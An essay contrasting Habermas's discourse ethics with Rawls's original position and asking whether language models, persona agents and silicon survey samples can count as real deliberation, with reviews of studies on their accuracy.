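# Whether simulated or AI-mediated deliberation counts as actual discourse

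## What Habermas and Rawls disagreed about

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons through which a group of people tries to decide what to do. Political philosophers connect it with legitimacy because they think a rule has a better claim on the people who live under it if they have argued it out, or at least would have agreed to it, than if somebody imposed it. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and can therefore answer questions and hold a conversation. Researchers now use language models to answer opinion surveys in place of people, to simulate panels of citizens arguing about a policy, and to draft statements that groups of real people go on to endorse. The results look much like those of deliberation. Whether they are the same thing depends partly on how the programs perform, and partly on a question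 philosophers were disputing decades earlier, which is whether the people a rule affects must actually argue about it or whether it is enough that they would agree to it under the right conditions.

The two best-known answers come from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist who died in March 2026, and John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social contract in political philosophy. Habermas asked for actual discourse, an exchange of reasons that really takes place among the people a norm affects, open to all of them and free of coercion. Rawls made central use of hypothetical acceptability, which means that people would accept something, or could not reasonably reject it, under specified conditions, whether or not they ever do accept it. This textbook contrast is roughly right, though the gap proved narrower than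 it suggests when the two men argued directly in 1995.

### The principles (D) and (U)

Habermas (1990) set out what he called discourse ethics in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, first published in German in 1983. He started from Immanuel Kant, who had told each person to act only on rules that he or she could will as laws for everyone, as if one conscientious person could check a norm on behalf of the whole world. Habermas kept the idea that a valid norm is one everybody could will, but had the people concerned test it together.

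*Communicative Ethics* (Habermas 1998), an extract from the longer essay *A Genealogical Analysis of the Cognitive Content of Morality*, gives the later wording of the theory's two principles. Under the discourse principle, (D), a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it while taking part in a practical discourse, meaning an argument about how people ought to act. Under the principle of universalization, (U), what they must be able to accept is the foreseeable results, including side effects, that everybody's observing the norm would have for each person's interests and values. The norm is valid if all of them could accept those results jointly and without coercion.

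Habermas used "acceptance" in a narrower sense than consent. Participants in a discourse accept a norm because the reasons offered have convinced them that it is right. A landlord and a tenant who agree on a rent halfway between their offers have consented to a contract, but each has done so for his own reasons.

Both principles contain the word "could", so a norm that nobody has ever debated might satisfy them. Habermas's definition of a valid norm therefore doesn't require actual agreement, and in that respect it is as hypothetical as anything in Rawls. Habermas required real argument for finding out whether a given norm meets the definition, and he had several reasons for thinking that no one could find this out alone.

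In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), Habermas treated each person as the final judge of their own interests, because taking part is the best protection against other people's distorted accounts of them. But he did not think people are infallible about themselves. They describe their needs in terms that come from a culture and a history and that others can criticise, so participants have to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and one another. An outsider who guesses at a person's interests misses that person's objections, while someone reflecting alone misses everyone else's.

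He also had a historical reason. Kant took people to be fairly alike in their interests and circumstances, so he could suppose that a thoughtful person can imagine being in everyone else's situation. Habermas thought that societies with many religions and ways of life could no longer assume this, and that each person now has to test the norm from within his or her own understanding of the world. He therefore called each participant's "yes" or "no" nonsubstitutable, meaning that nobody else can give it. Thomas McCarthy, in his introduction to the English edition of Habermas's 1983 book, concluded that arguments conducted inside one mind, including the theorist's, cannot replace a real discourse.

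Habermas also argued that agreement on a norm helps make the norm valid, whereas agreement on a factual statement only indicates that the statement is true. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of what people would say lacks the contribution that their actual agreement makes to validity, much as a perfect election forecast puts nobody in office. If he is wrong, and real argument matters only as the most reliable method of discovering which norms are valid, a better method could in principle replace it. The "could" in (D) fits this second view better, but Habermas wrote that discovery and construction are interwoven in moral insight, which leaves the question unresolved.

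### The original position

Rawls began from a different problem, which is that people who know they are rich, devout or gifted tend to favour principles that suit people like themselves. He therefore imagined representatives who choose the principles that will govern their society's main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", and he called this imagined situation the original position. The representatives do not know their class, social status, talents, idea of a good life, or even which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work. They also know that, whatever their plans turn out to be, they will want what Rawls called primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

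Each party wants as much as possible for the person he or she represents and takes no interest in how the others do. Fairness comes from the set-up rather than from the parties' kindness or fair-mindedness, because a party who could turn out to be anyone has to protect everyone's interests. Rawls argued that the parties would settle on two principles. The first gives every citizen the same basic liberties. The second opens public offices to all on equal terms and permits social and economic inequalities only where they also benefit the worst off.

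The original position is hypothetical, and a reader can work through every step of it alone. Rawls later added a different kind of test. In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), he took it as a permanent fact that people living under free institutions come to hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, so a shared conception of justice cannot rest on any one of them. He hoped for what he called an overlapping consensus, in which Catholics, Muslims, secular liberals and others each endorse the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own doctrine.

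### The exchange of 1995

The *Journal of Philosophy* published essays by both Habermas and Rawls in its March 1995 issue. Habermas's appeared first, and in it he called their disagreement a family quarrel, since both men were trying to restate Kant's practical philosophy for their own time.

The charge people most often associate with Habermas, that one person can carry out Rawls's procedure alone, predates this exchange. He made it in the 1983 book, where he classed Rawls with Kant. Rubio Carracedo quotes the passage in *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»* and finds it accurate in places and exaggerated in others. Part of Habermas's complaint was that a philosopher who can justify basic norms alone presents them as an expert, when he should offer them as one participant in a public argument.

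By 1995, in *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, his half of the exchange, Habermas had a subtler case. He granted that Rawls had meant to replace Kant's solitary test with something shared, since the original position has several parties on equal terms. But he thought the veil of ignorance undoes this. Without anything to distinguish them, the parties all see the world from one imposed perspective and, one might add, have nothing left to tell each other. Habermas wanted people to keep their differences and work through them in discourse, where they take up one another's perspectives, criticise the terms in which they have described their needs, and gradually work out what they have in common.

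Because the veil removes people's differences at the start, the theorist must also show that it hides every particular viewpoint that could bias the choice, but nothing that free and equal citizens might later have good reason to raise. Rawls lifts the veil in stages, as people frame a constitution, pass laws and apply them, and the new information must not undermine the principles already chosen. The theorist therefore has to foresee, on the citizens' behalf, much of what he kept from the parties. Habermas also doubted that parties who think only of their own side's advantage could properly represent citizens who have a sense of justice, or could see a right as anything other than one more good to distribute.

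Habermas's other main complaint was about the overlapping consensus. A survey could record whether people accept a principle, but a principle is acceptable in Habermas's sense only if the reasons for it are good enough that it deserves acceptance. If every religious group in a country accepted a conception of justice because it keeps the peace, this would show that it is useful for stability but not that it is correct. Habermas suspected Rawls of confusing acceptance with acceptability. Rawls had described the aim of his theory as practical, to provide a basis for willing political agreement, and had declined to call the theory true.

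Rawls had allowed that his principles might fail to win support, and that one would then have to see whether changing them would help. Habermas took him to be thinking of real discourses among real citizens, whose outcome is open. A philosopher can try to anticipate how these discourses will go, Habermas wrote, but a "more or less realistic simulation of real discourses" cannot enter the theory the way a derivation can, because the citizens are by then debating the theory's own premises. By "simulation" he meant a philosopher's reflections, not something run on a machine, as the word might suggest today.

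Finally, Habermas worried that if all the essential arguments about legitimacy have already taken place within Rawls's theory, citizens inherit a finished constitution. They could preserve it but not experience it as their own project.

Rawls answered the charge of solitude by saying that the original position is a device of representation, a model for working out what follows if citizens are free and equal and if certain facts, such as a person's wealth, don't count as reasons for principles of justice. The parties are figures inside the model, and citizens themselves judge, over time, individually and in their associations, whether the model is any good and whether to adopt its principles. Rawls called this wider discussion an "omnilogue", a conversation that includes everyone, and he gave the philosopher no more authority in it than any other citizen.

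Rawls answered the complaint about acceptance by dividing justification into three stages. The first, pro tanto justification, draws on political values alone. It is complete when those values, suitably ordered, give reasonable answers to all or nearly all questions about constitutional essentials and basic justice, but it remains provisional because a citizen's other values might outweigh them. In the second, full justification, each citizen fits the conception into their own religious or philosophical doctrine and decides how much political values weigh against other values. The third, public justification, occurs when all reasonable citizens have done this and take account of the fact that the others have too. At this stage, it matters only that the others' doctrines support the shared conception, not what those doctrines contain. Rawls distinguished the resulting consensus from the kind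 a politician seeks by surveying existing interests and drafting a policy to bring enough of them together. The theorist works out the conception first, without adjusting it to existing doctrines, and then sees whether it can gain support.

De Oliveira (2000), in *Critique of Public Reason Revisited*, observes that Rawls concentrated on the overlapping consensus and on the relation between liberal rights and democracy, and much less on the design of the original position. Rawls nonetheless concedes a great deal in his short answer about the omnilogue. If real citizens have to judge the original position, then a hypothetical agreement justifies nothing until actual people have considered it, and Rawls is closer to Habermas than his reputation suggests. They still disagree about whether people have to consider it together. In Rawls's full justification, each citizen works alone or among fellow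 believers, and public justification adds the knowledge that others have reached the same conclusion for their own reasons. Habermas objected in a 1996 rejoinder that citizens who observe that everyone else accepts a principle have not thereby convinced one another of it. That seems correct as a description. Whether it is a defect depends on how far people of different faiths can expect to convince one another of anything beyond the principles themselves, and Rawls was less hopeful about this than Habermas.

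Rawls also made a counter-charge, which Gledhill (2011) describes in *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure*. Habermas claimed to offer only a procedure and to leave the substance to the participants. Rawls replied that the procedure can promise reasonable results only to the extent that it meets the conditions of ideal discourse, and that those conditions already have moral content. He added that a legislature can follow its procedures faithfully and still pass unjust laws, and that a society that lets this go on long enough stops being well ordered. Gledhill agrees that Habermas relied on a substantive value, autonomy, but thinks Rawls misread the term "procedure", which Habermas used to mean a practice of argument arranged so that people may presume its results are acceptable.

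### Whether the two procedures are rivals

James Gordon Finlayson, in his 2019 book on the debate, argues that readers are wrong to set Habermas's (U) against Rawls's original position. *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* (Kędziora, 2019) summarises this objection before disputing it. (U) tests moral norms, which concern how any person may treat any other. The original position yields principles for a society's main political and economic institutions, and these principles affect individuals only indirectly, through institutions backed by the force of law. On Finlayson's account, the two philosophers meant different things by "justice", so neither procedure can refute the other. Gledhill also notes that Rawls used the word for principles that assign rights and distribute the benefits and burdens of cooperation, whereas Habermas used it for the validity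 of norms in general, the moral counterpart of truth.

Habermas and Rawls match more closely in their writing on law. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas applied (D) to legislation: a statute is legitimate only if all citizens can assent to it in a law-making process that proceeds by argument and is itself set up by law. Rawls similarly held that a government uses its power legitimately when it acts under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can endorse as reasonable and rational people. Both men are writing about coercive law, and both use the word "can".

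Kędziora thinks the mismatch is smaller than Finlayson suggests. Rawls derived constitutions and statutes step by step from his principles of justice, so those principles stand above the law much as moral norms do, and Habermas had grounds for treating them as moral. Even if Finlayson is right, his objection only blocks the inference that Rawls's principles must be defective because they didn't come from the kind of dialogue (U) calls for. It leaves open the narrower question of whether a result worked out without the people concerned can replace one they reached themselves, since that question arises for both moral norms and laws.

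### Votes at 16

Rawls's original position does not directly settle whether to lower the voting age from 18 to 16, because the parties choose only general principles, including equal political liberties. The question comes up at the next stage, where delegates frame a constitution with the veil partly raised. They know general facts about their society, such as how long children stay at school and how much 16-year-olds tend to know about politics, but not their own age, income or party. Since they might be 15 or 70, they cannot simply favour pensioners. They will also notice that a minimum age differs from a bar on women or on a racial minority, because everyone who lives long enough gets past it. They weigh the loss of two years of voting out of a whole life against the risk of less well-informed elections.

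Real citizens can do something similar. Rawls asked them to imagine themselves as legislators and consider which laws they would think it most reasonable to pass, for reasons that other free and equal citizens might reasonably accept. On whether 16-year-olds should vote, they could argue that people who pay tax and live under the law should have a say in it, or that voters need some maturity of judgment, but not that their own party would gain. One careful person could work through these arguments and defend a conclusion either way without consulting any 16-year-olds.

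Under (U), the first step is to identify everyone affected. The proposal affects 16- and 17-year-olds, younger children, parents, teachers, and adult voters, whose share of the electorate shrinks a little. Habermas admitted to discourse anyone who can speak, act and contribute something relevant, so teenagers can take part even though they cannot vote. Suppose an adult says that 16-year-olds would only copy their parents. An apprentice answers that she disagrees with hers about most things and that she pays tax on her wages. A teacher raises a side effect that nobody had listed, campaigning in classrooms. Then a 16-year-old boy says he would rather not have the responsibility yet, and the apprentice, who had been speaking for her age group, has to reconsider whether she can. Participants revise how they describe themselves as well as their positions. At the end each of them says yes or no,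 and they have not reached agreement if anyone's reason for saying no remains unanswered.

Finlayson's objection applies here, since the voting age is a matter of law. For Habermas, the right forum would be a legislative process open to all citizens. That makes the example awkward, because the voting age determines who elects the legislature that will set it.

No country can bring together everyone such a law affects. The nearest practical substitute is a mini-public. This is a small group, usually chosen by lot to reflect a population, that deliberates on a public question. A few dozen or a few hundred people hear evidence, argue and report, and the millions who were not there have to decide how much weight to give the report. A language model could reason as the delegate behind the veil, speak as the apprentice, or write up what the members of the mini-public have in common. These uses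 are very different, and the dispute between Habermas and Rawls raises four questions about each of them.

1. Who takes part? Habermas wanted everyone concerned, each giving an answer that nobody else can give. Rawls let imaginary representatives choose inside the model, but left the verdict on the model to all citizens.
2. Can they answer for what they say? A speaker in a discourse raises validity claims, claims to truth, rightness or sincerity that others can ask him or her to defend. The parties in the original position owe nobody an explanation.
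3. Do reasons given by others change views? Behind the veil no party has anything to learn from another. In a discourse people may come to revise even their account of their own interests, which does not happen when someone merely adds up the opinions they arrived with.
4. Who accepts the result, and can they withdraw acceptance? Acceptability is a matter of reasons, while acceptance is something a particular person does at a particular time and may take back when a better argument turns up. Habermas wanted each generation of citizens to be able to reopen its constitution in this way. An agreement among imaginary parties leaves no one in a position to do so.

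## Whether a language model can take part in discourse

Habermas's demand that people answer for what they say comes from the theory of speech he set out in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Suppose a woman asks the man in the flat above to turn his music down because her baby is asleep. She implicitly makes three claims, which Habermas called validity claims. She claims truth about the objective world (there is a baby and it is asleep), rightness under norms the two neighbours share (she may ask this of him), and sincerity about her own mind (she means what she says). The man can reject any of them. He might reply that he can hear the baby crying, that he may play what he likes at three in the afternoon, or that she has complained daily since he moved in and the baby is an excuse.

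According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, a speaker who raises such claims implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons for them if necessary, and the hearer is free to accept or reject them. Usually the hearer doesn't ask for the reasons. Ordinary talk becomes discourse when the hearer does ask and the two start to examine the disputed claim.

Habermas also held that to understand an utterance is to know what reasons would make it acceptable. The philosopher Joseph Heath objects that this may hold only for claims to truth, since one can understand a statement that something is right without knowing how anyone would justify it. If Heath is correct, a program's sentences could be meaningful even if nothing backed their claims to rightness and sincerity, but that would not settle whether anyone had to defend them.

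In what Habermas called communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching agreement on validity claims. In strategic action, a person tries to influence others to achieve an end already chosen. The woman could get the same quiet strategically by threatening to call the landlord or by inventing a baby. The lie about the baby works only because the man thinks her request is honest, and Habermas inferred that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. Most commentators think he failed to prove this in general, but one can keep the distinction between the two kinds of action without the proof. Several commentators add that he was wrong to assume strategic actors must be selfish.

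Habermas listed four things that people who argue seriously have to presuppose: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to contribute, participants mean what they say, and only reasons sway their yes or no. Taken literally, the first would let in a language model, since it can produce relevant contributions, but the requirement that participants mean what they say might keep it out.

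### Monti's argument

Habermas never discussed language models at length. The philosopher Paolo Monti worked out an answer from Habermas's theory in *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024) and partly revised it in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026).

Monti starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that language. Habermas had widened competence into communicative competence, the know-how people need to raise validity claims and respond to those of others. Monti grants that language models' performance is remarkable and that they have mastered the forms of language, but he denies that they have communicative competence, except at second hand.

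His main premise is that each validity claim depends on a relation between the speaker and some part of the world. People can make claims to truth because they live in the natural world and can check things in it, whereas a model's statements depend on whatever support the people who wrote its training texts had. Claims to rightness depend on social relationships among people who treat each other as equals. Others judge a speaker's sincerity by comparing what she does with what she says she feels, and he argues that a model has no feelings to report. He concludes that because models lack these relations, they don't raise validity claims as people do.

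He then gives two reasons for denying that models are communicative agents. First, agents recognise one another as people who can account for what they do. They acquire this status by growing up in what Habermas called a lifeworld, the shared background of knowledge, habits and relationships that people rely on to understand each other. Models learn from text written by people who had lifeworlds, but have none of their own. Second, agents can reconsider the rules they follow when given a reason. A model will correct a mistake or change its tone, but its developers set its guidelines, and if they ban a word, it cannot contest or revise the ban.

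Monti calls such systems "linguistic machines", speakers that perform communication without communicative agency. A chatbot can convince its user of something, but the user can't convince it in return, even if it produces a sentence saying it is convinced. The exchange is therefore one-sided, which was also Habermas's objection to moral reasoning carried out by one person alone.

Part of this argument is now out of date. Monti wrote in 2024 that models had no actions to show apart from their writing, though he expected this to change. Models now search for sources, run programs and inspect the results, so a statement that some piece of software fails in leap years may rest on a test the system ran a minute earlier. Readers can also compare a model's behaviour with its words, but this helps them judge its sincerity only if the system has something to be sincere about. Monti has become more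 definite on that question. He wrote in the earlier paper that there was no subjective state "we know of", and in the later one that there are none.

The banned word is not a very good example either. Many models will, if asked, produce a decent case against one of their developers' rules, but the case usually changes nothing, either for that model or for the next person who uses it. An employee bound by a confidentiality rule can at least resign, or break the rule and take the consequences. The point about rightness seems to me the hardest to answer, at least for anyone who accepts Habermas's framework. In that framework, a speaker can claim something from others as a right only within a relationship where each can make demands on the other, and better tools do not create that relationship.

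### Whether it matters who gives a reason

An obvious reply to Monti is that Habermas wanted nothing to count in a discourse except the better argument, so it shouldn't matter who or what produced it. An author's politics, for example, are no reason to dismiss a proof. In the debate over votes at 16, a model might point out that if elections are five years apart, someone who turns 18 the day after one will be almost 23 before voting in the next. With a voting age of 16, someone who just missed an election would be almost 21. Anyone can check the arithmetic and decide how much it matters, whether a person or a machine made the point.

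Monti accepts more of this than his conclusion might suggest. He calls language models authors, and thinks they can help a public discussion by explaining difficult ideas, summarising different views or introducing neglected ones. They may also help people who are at a disadvantage in debate because of a disability or a lack of education. But he adds, following Habermas, that readers understand a text by working out its author's reasons, and with a model they can only proceed "as if" there were such reasons. This makes little difference to the point about 23-year-olds, because readers who check it supply the reasons themselves.

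Whether a person or a program produced a contribution matters little for an argument that anyone can check, but it matters a great deal for testimony. "I'm 16 and I'd vote the way my father told me to" is evidence because of who says it. If a program generated the sentence, it is at best a guess about what some 16-year-olds would say. First-person statements like this are central to Habermas's moral theory, which relies on people's own accounts of their interests. Reports of fact fall in between. If a model generates the claim that turnout rose in a town that let 16-year-olds vote, somebody has to find the figures to check it.

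The reply also applies to arguments one at a time, whereas Monti worries about what happens when millions of people talk to the same few systems. Whoever controls a model can influence the vocabulary it uses to discuss immigration, for example, and its users may come to describe their own needs in that vocabulary. He calls this linguistic value capture, adapting a term that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses for cases where people with richer values start to reason with an institution's explicit, usually simplified statement of a value instead. Even if every argument the users read were sound, the company controlling the model would still have influenced which considerations came to mind. In Habermas's terms, the company would be acting strategically, whether or not the program is. Monti presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

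### Arguing, answering and accepting

Much of the disagreement about whether a model can "take part" comes from treating three roles as one: supplying an argument, being answerable for a claim, and having the standing to accept or refuse a norm. Even among humans, someone can have one of these roles without having all three. A Canadian expert on elections can tell a British parliamentary committee what happened when other countries lowered the voting age, and she has to defend her figures if members question them. But she has no say in whether 16-year-olds in Britain should vote, because she won't live under the law. A newborn in Leeds will live under it but can't make an argument or answer for a claim.

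Monti accepts that language models can supply arguments but denies that they can be answerable for claims. He proposes that people answer for the claims instead, as "moral proxies". Under his proposal, anyone who brings machine-written text into a public debate should disclose where it came from and be ready to respond when others contest it. A councillor who reads out a chatbot's argument would then have to defend it as she would a briefing from her staff. Monti doesn't hold her responsible for it in quite the same way as for her own words. He divides responsibility among the system's owners and developers, its users, and people who share its output, and would decide case by case who played the decisive part.

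Spreading responsibility across a company and its customers may be a fair way to assign blame, but it works less well in an argument. A challenge needs a particular person to answer it, and here each party can refer the questioner to the others. A proxy also can't answer for some claims. The councillor can check a figure and defend a proposal as fair, but she can't vouch for the sincerity of "I'm frightened of losing my home" unless it is true of her or of somebody she has spoken to.

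The argument also implies that models lack the standing to accept or refuse a norm, since on Monti's account only an agent can take a position. A simpler reason to deny them that standing applies however models work or develop. Under (D), the people concerned must accept the norm, and Monti himself observes that democratic legitimacy requires the people who deliberate to correspond substantially to the people the outcome affects. A future model that met all of his conditions would be in the position of the Canadian expert. It could argue, answer for its claims and perhaps change its mind, but its acceptance would not count as any 16-year-old's. If the norm also affected the model, its acceptance might count, but only as its own.

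### Speaking for people who cannot speak

Newborns are a harder case for discourse ethics than experts. Discourse ethics holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in argument, so those who cannot argue need someone else to raise their interests. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, points out that infants, some people with intellectual disabilities, and animals are owed moral consideration even though they cannot join the discussion.

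Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017), the German philosopher who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, held that people who argue with one another must concern themselves with all human needs "as potential claims", provided that argument can reconcile those needs with everyone else's. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* quotes this basic principle. On this wording, a need counts even if the person who has it has never put it into words. Van Hengel, in *Sustainability as Intergenerational Environmental Justice*, applies Apel's and Habermas's theories to people not yet born and derives a moral norm of ecological sustainability. Apel's principle does not settle who may state such needs on others' behalf, or how anyone could tell whether they had been stated correctly.

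In *Legitimation Crisis*, published in German in 1973, Habermas asked how a critic could show that a society suppresses interests its members share when the members aren't complaining. He suggested asking how they would have interpreted their needs, and which norms they would have accepted, if they had been able to decide through discourse and had known enough about their society's constraints. The critic answers through a "representatively simulated discourse" between groups whose interests conflict, openly or potentially. Habermas called this an advocacy role.

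Habermas attached conditions to it. The critic may not simply adopt the goals of a favoured group, because such partisanship would escape the demand for reasons, and may not divide people into groups arbitrarily. Above all, the outcome is only a hypothesis, and Habermas wrote that direct confirmation would take a practical discourse "among the very individuals or groups involved". Short of that, the critic can look for indirect support. If tenants and landlords really have the interests the critic ascribes to them, those interests should help predict what they will fight about. Other possible signs are gaps between a constitution's promises and actual practice, and rules that keep certain demands out of politics.

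Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, was warier of speaking for others. He criticised the Marxist idea of an avant-garde that acts on behalf of society without having to answer to it. He asked whether it wasn't obscene for people who benefit from past injustices to expect the posthumous consent of the victims. He also admitted that a theory limited to beings who can speak and act could not fully account for people's compassion for tortured animals. In a later discussion, which Monti quotes, he partly filled this gap by saying that when animals take part in human social life, people assume a "fiduciary responsibility" for their claims, much as a trustee does for someone else's property.

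Together, these passages allow advocacy when those concerned cannot speak, or when something stops them from recognising or voicing their interests. The advocate must give reasons, be accountable to others, and treat the result as provisional. Parents who speak for a baby meet these conditions reasonably well, because other adults can challenge them and the child may later tell them they were wrong.

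A persona agent is a language model instructed to speak as a person with a given profile, for instance a 17-year-old apprentice electrician in Leeds. It could help parents speaking for their baby by generating considerations they had missed, and the parents would still answer for what they say. Unlike the baby, the apprentice could tell us what she thinks if we asked her. *Legitimation Crisis* still leaves room for simulating people who are able to speak, since Habermas was writing about living people, many of whom a sociologist could have interviewed. Workers who are afraid of their employer may tell an interviewer that they are content, and a simulation of what they are holding back would be a legitimate hypothesis.

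A language model learns mostly from what people have written, and people are likely to write less about interests that their society suppresses. Persona agents may therefore be least reliable when interests are suppressed, which is also when there would be the best reason to use them.

No such obstacle prevents the apprentice from speaking about the voting age. A council might use a persona agent to prepare for a meeting with apprentices, by anticipating their objections or trying out its questions. This would fit Habermas's conditions, because the council then asks the apprentices themselves. If it uses the agent in place of the meeting, it treats a hypothesis about their views as a finding, even though it could easily have asked them. People could at least confront the avant-garde that Habermas criticised, but the apprentices may never learn that a program has spoken in their name, and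 so may have no chance to object.

The council could fairly answer that it can't meet every apprentice, and that the six who come to a meeting also speak for thousands who don't. Those six may well be less typical than a carefully built set of profiles. But each of them says yes or no for herself, can be asked why, and has to face other apprentices afterwards. A persona agent's "yes" commits nobody, and any apprentice can overrule it on her own behalf, however closely its profile matches hers.

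## Synthetic respondents and digital representatives

A survey answer doesn't commit anybody either. Someone who tells a pollster that 16-year-olds should vote has not agreed to a law, and the pollster only wants to describe what people think. Persona agents could therefore be useful evidence of what people would accept, if they answer as those people would. Researchers have tried to achieve this in three main ways: giving a model a demographic profile, giving it a long interview with a particular person, or training it to act for somebody in a group decision.

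### Demographic profiles

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the silicon sample, a set of survey answers that persona agents give in place of human respondents. They took the details of real people from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned them into short first-person backstories, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." They then had GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, complete a sentence like "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded which candidate it gave the higher probability.

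"Out of One, Many" takes its backstories from real survey respondents because the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of the US population. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the method estimates P(V) as the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all the backstories. The survey provides P(B), the share of people with each backstory, and GPT-3 estimates P(V | B), the probability that a person with that backstory votes that way. This corrects for training text that over-represents some groups, such as young men, but not for errors in the model's predictions of how those groups vote.

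GPT-3 estimated support for Donald Trump in 2016 at 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES). For 2020, after its training data ended, it estimated 47.2%, compared with 41.2% among respondents. Its predictions matched respondents' own reported votes in 87% of cases in 2016 and 89% in 2020. But the backstories used to prompt it included party and ideology, which make most American votes easy to predict. The match rate was 97% among strong partisans, but among independents in 2020 it was 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

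In another test, Argyle and colleagues had 2,873 people read lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. The readers thought that a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. But a list can sound human without being what the person in the backstory would have written. Argyle and colleagues suggested that researchers use silicon samples to try out question wording and pick hypotheses before paying for human respondents. They did not say that GPT-3 could simulate a specific individual.

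Later work was less encouraging. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 the profiles of 7,530 ANES respondents and asked how warmly each would feel, from 0 to 100, towards groups such as Muslims, Christians and liberals. Every average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, a fairly generous standard. But the answers varied much less than human answers do, and the synthetic Democrats and Republicans disliked each other more than real ones did. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in partisan hostility since 2012, a researcher would need to interview 129 people according to the human data, but only 16 according to the synthetic data.

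Bisbee and colleagues also ran the regressions political scientists typically use to see how feelings vary with age, income, race and so on. The synthetic data gave a significantly different coefficient 48% of the time, and in about a third of those cases the sign was wrong. The results also changed over time. With the same prompt, a rating of 20 in April 2023 corresponded on average to about 34 in July, because OpenAI had updated the model in between. These are old models, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT 5.4 still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

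Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether language models given a demographic persona answer more like members of that group or like outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers compared both sets of answers with the output of four language models. For several groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the output was often closer to the outsiders' imitations. When prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

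Wang and colleagues attribute this to how developers train the models. Text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, so when a passage names an identity, the writer may well be an outsider describing the group. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, which favours a group's most typical answer over the range of answers its members give. They call this flattening, and found it in all four models. Using a name that suggests an identity, instead of stating the identity, somewhat reduced the first problem, and changing the sampling settings somewhat reduced flattening. The models date from 2023, and Wang and colleagues limit their explanation to the usual kind of training on online text.

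### Matching an average and matching a person

Suppose that 60 of 100 apprentices favour votes at 16 and 40 oppose it. One silicon sample has 60 agents that answer yes and 40 that answer no, assigned to the apprentices at random. It reproduces the overall level of support exactly, and its expected number of correct individual answers is 52 (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4, times 100). In another sample, all 100 agents answer yes. It overestimates support by 40 points but gives the correct answer for 60 individuals. A method can therefore be more accurate about individuals while being less accurate about the group, and neither sample contains any information about which apprentices are opposed.

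When answers are on a scale, predicting them closely is also different from telling people apart. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that answers 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it correctly identifies who feels less in control.

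The average is usually what matters in an opinion poll, but it is not enough for a discourse in Habermas's sense, where the majority still has to answer the minority's objections. A simulation that represents the majority accurately but misses the minority leaves those objections out.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares real Americans' answers about abortion with those of synthetic respondents. Among the real respondents, 60% said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 62% of the synthetic ones. But 11% of the real respondents said it should be illegal in all cases, and none of the synthetic ones did.

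### Long interviews

A demographic profile leaves out most of what distinguishes people who share it. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to capture these differences by having an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The interviewer asked about their life stories and their views on society, and improvised follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

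To simulate a participant, the researchers put the transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They had removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too much with the interview or with other items. They first used GPT-4o, then repeated the work in 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. They measured accuracy by how often the simulation matched the participant's answers to 150 GSS questions. The last column divides this by how often participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

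| What the prediction uses | Same answer as the participant | Relative to the participant's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

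The 85% accuracy often quoted for these agents comes from the first version of the work. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is a relative figure, not the share of answers the agents got right. It also looks better than it is, because giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75%. Still, the interviews helped a lot, adding ten percentage points to that baseline, while the demographic profile added about one.

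Some of the gain came from things participants had more or less told the interviewer. The transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews did not help in the economic games, where people decided how much money to keep or share. No prompted simulation came closer to people's choices in those games than the average choice did.

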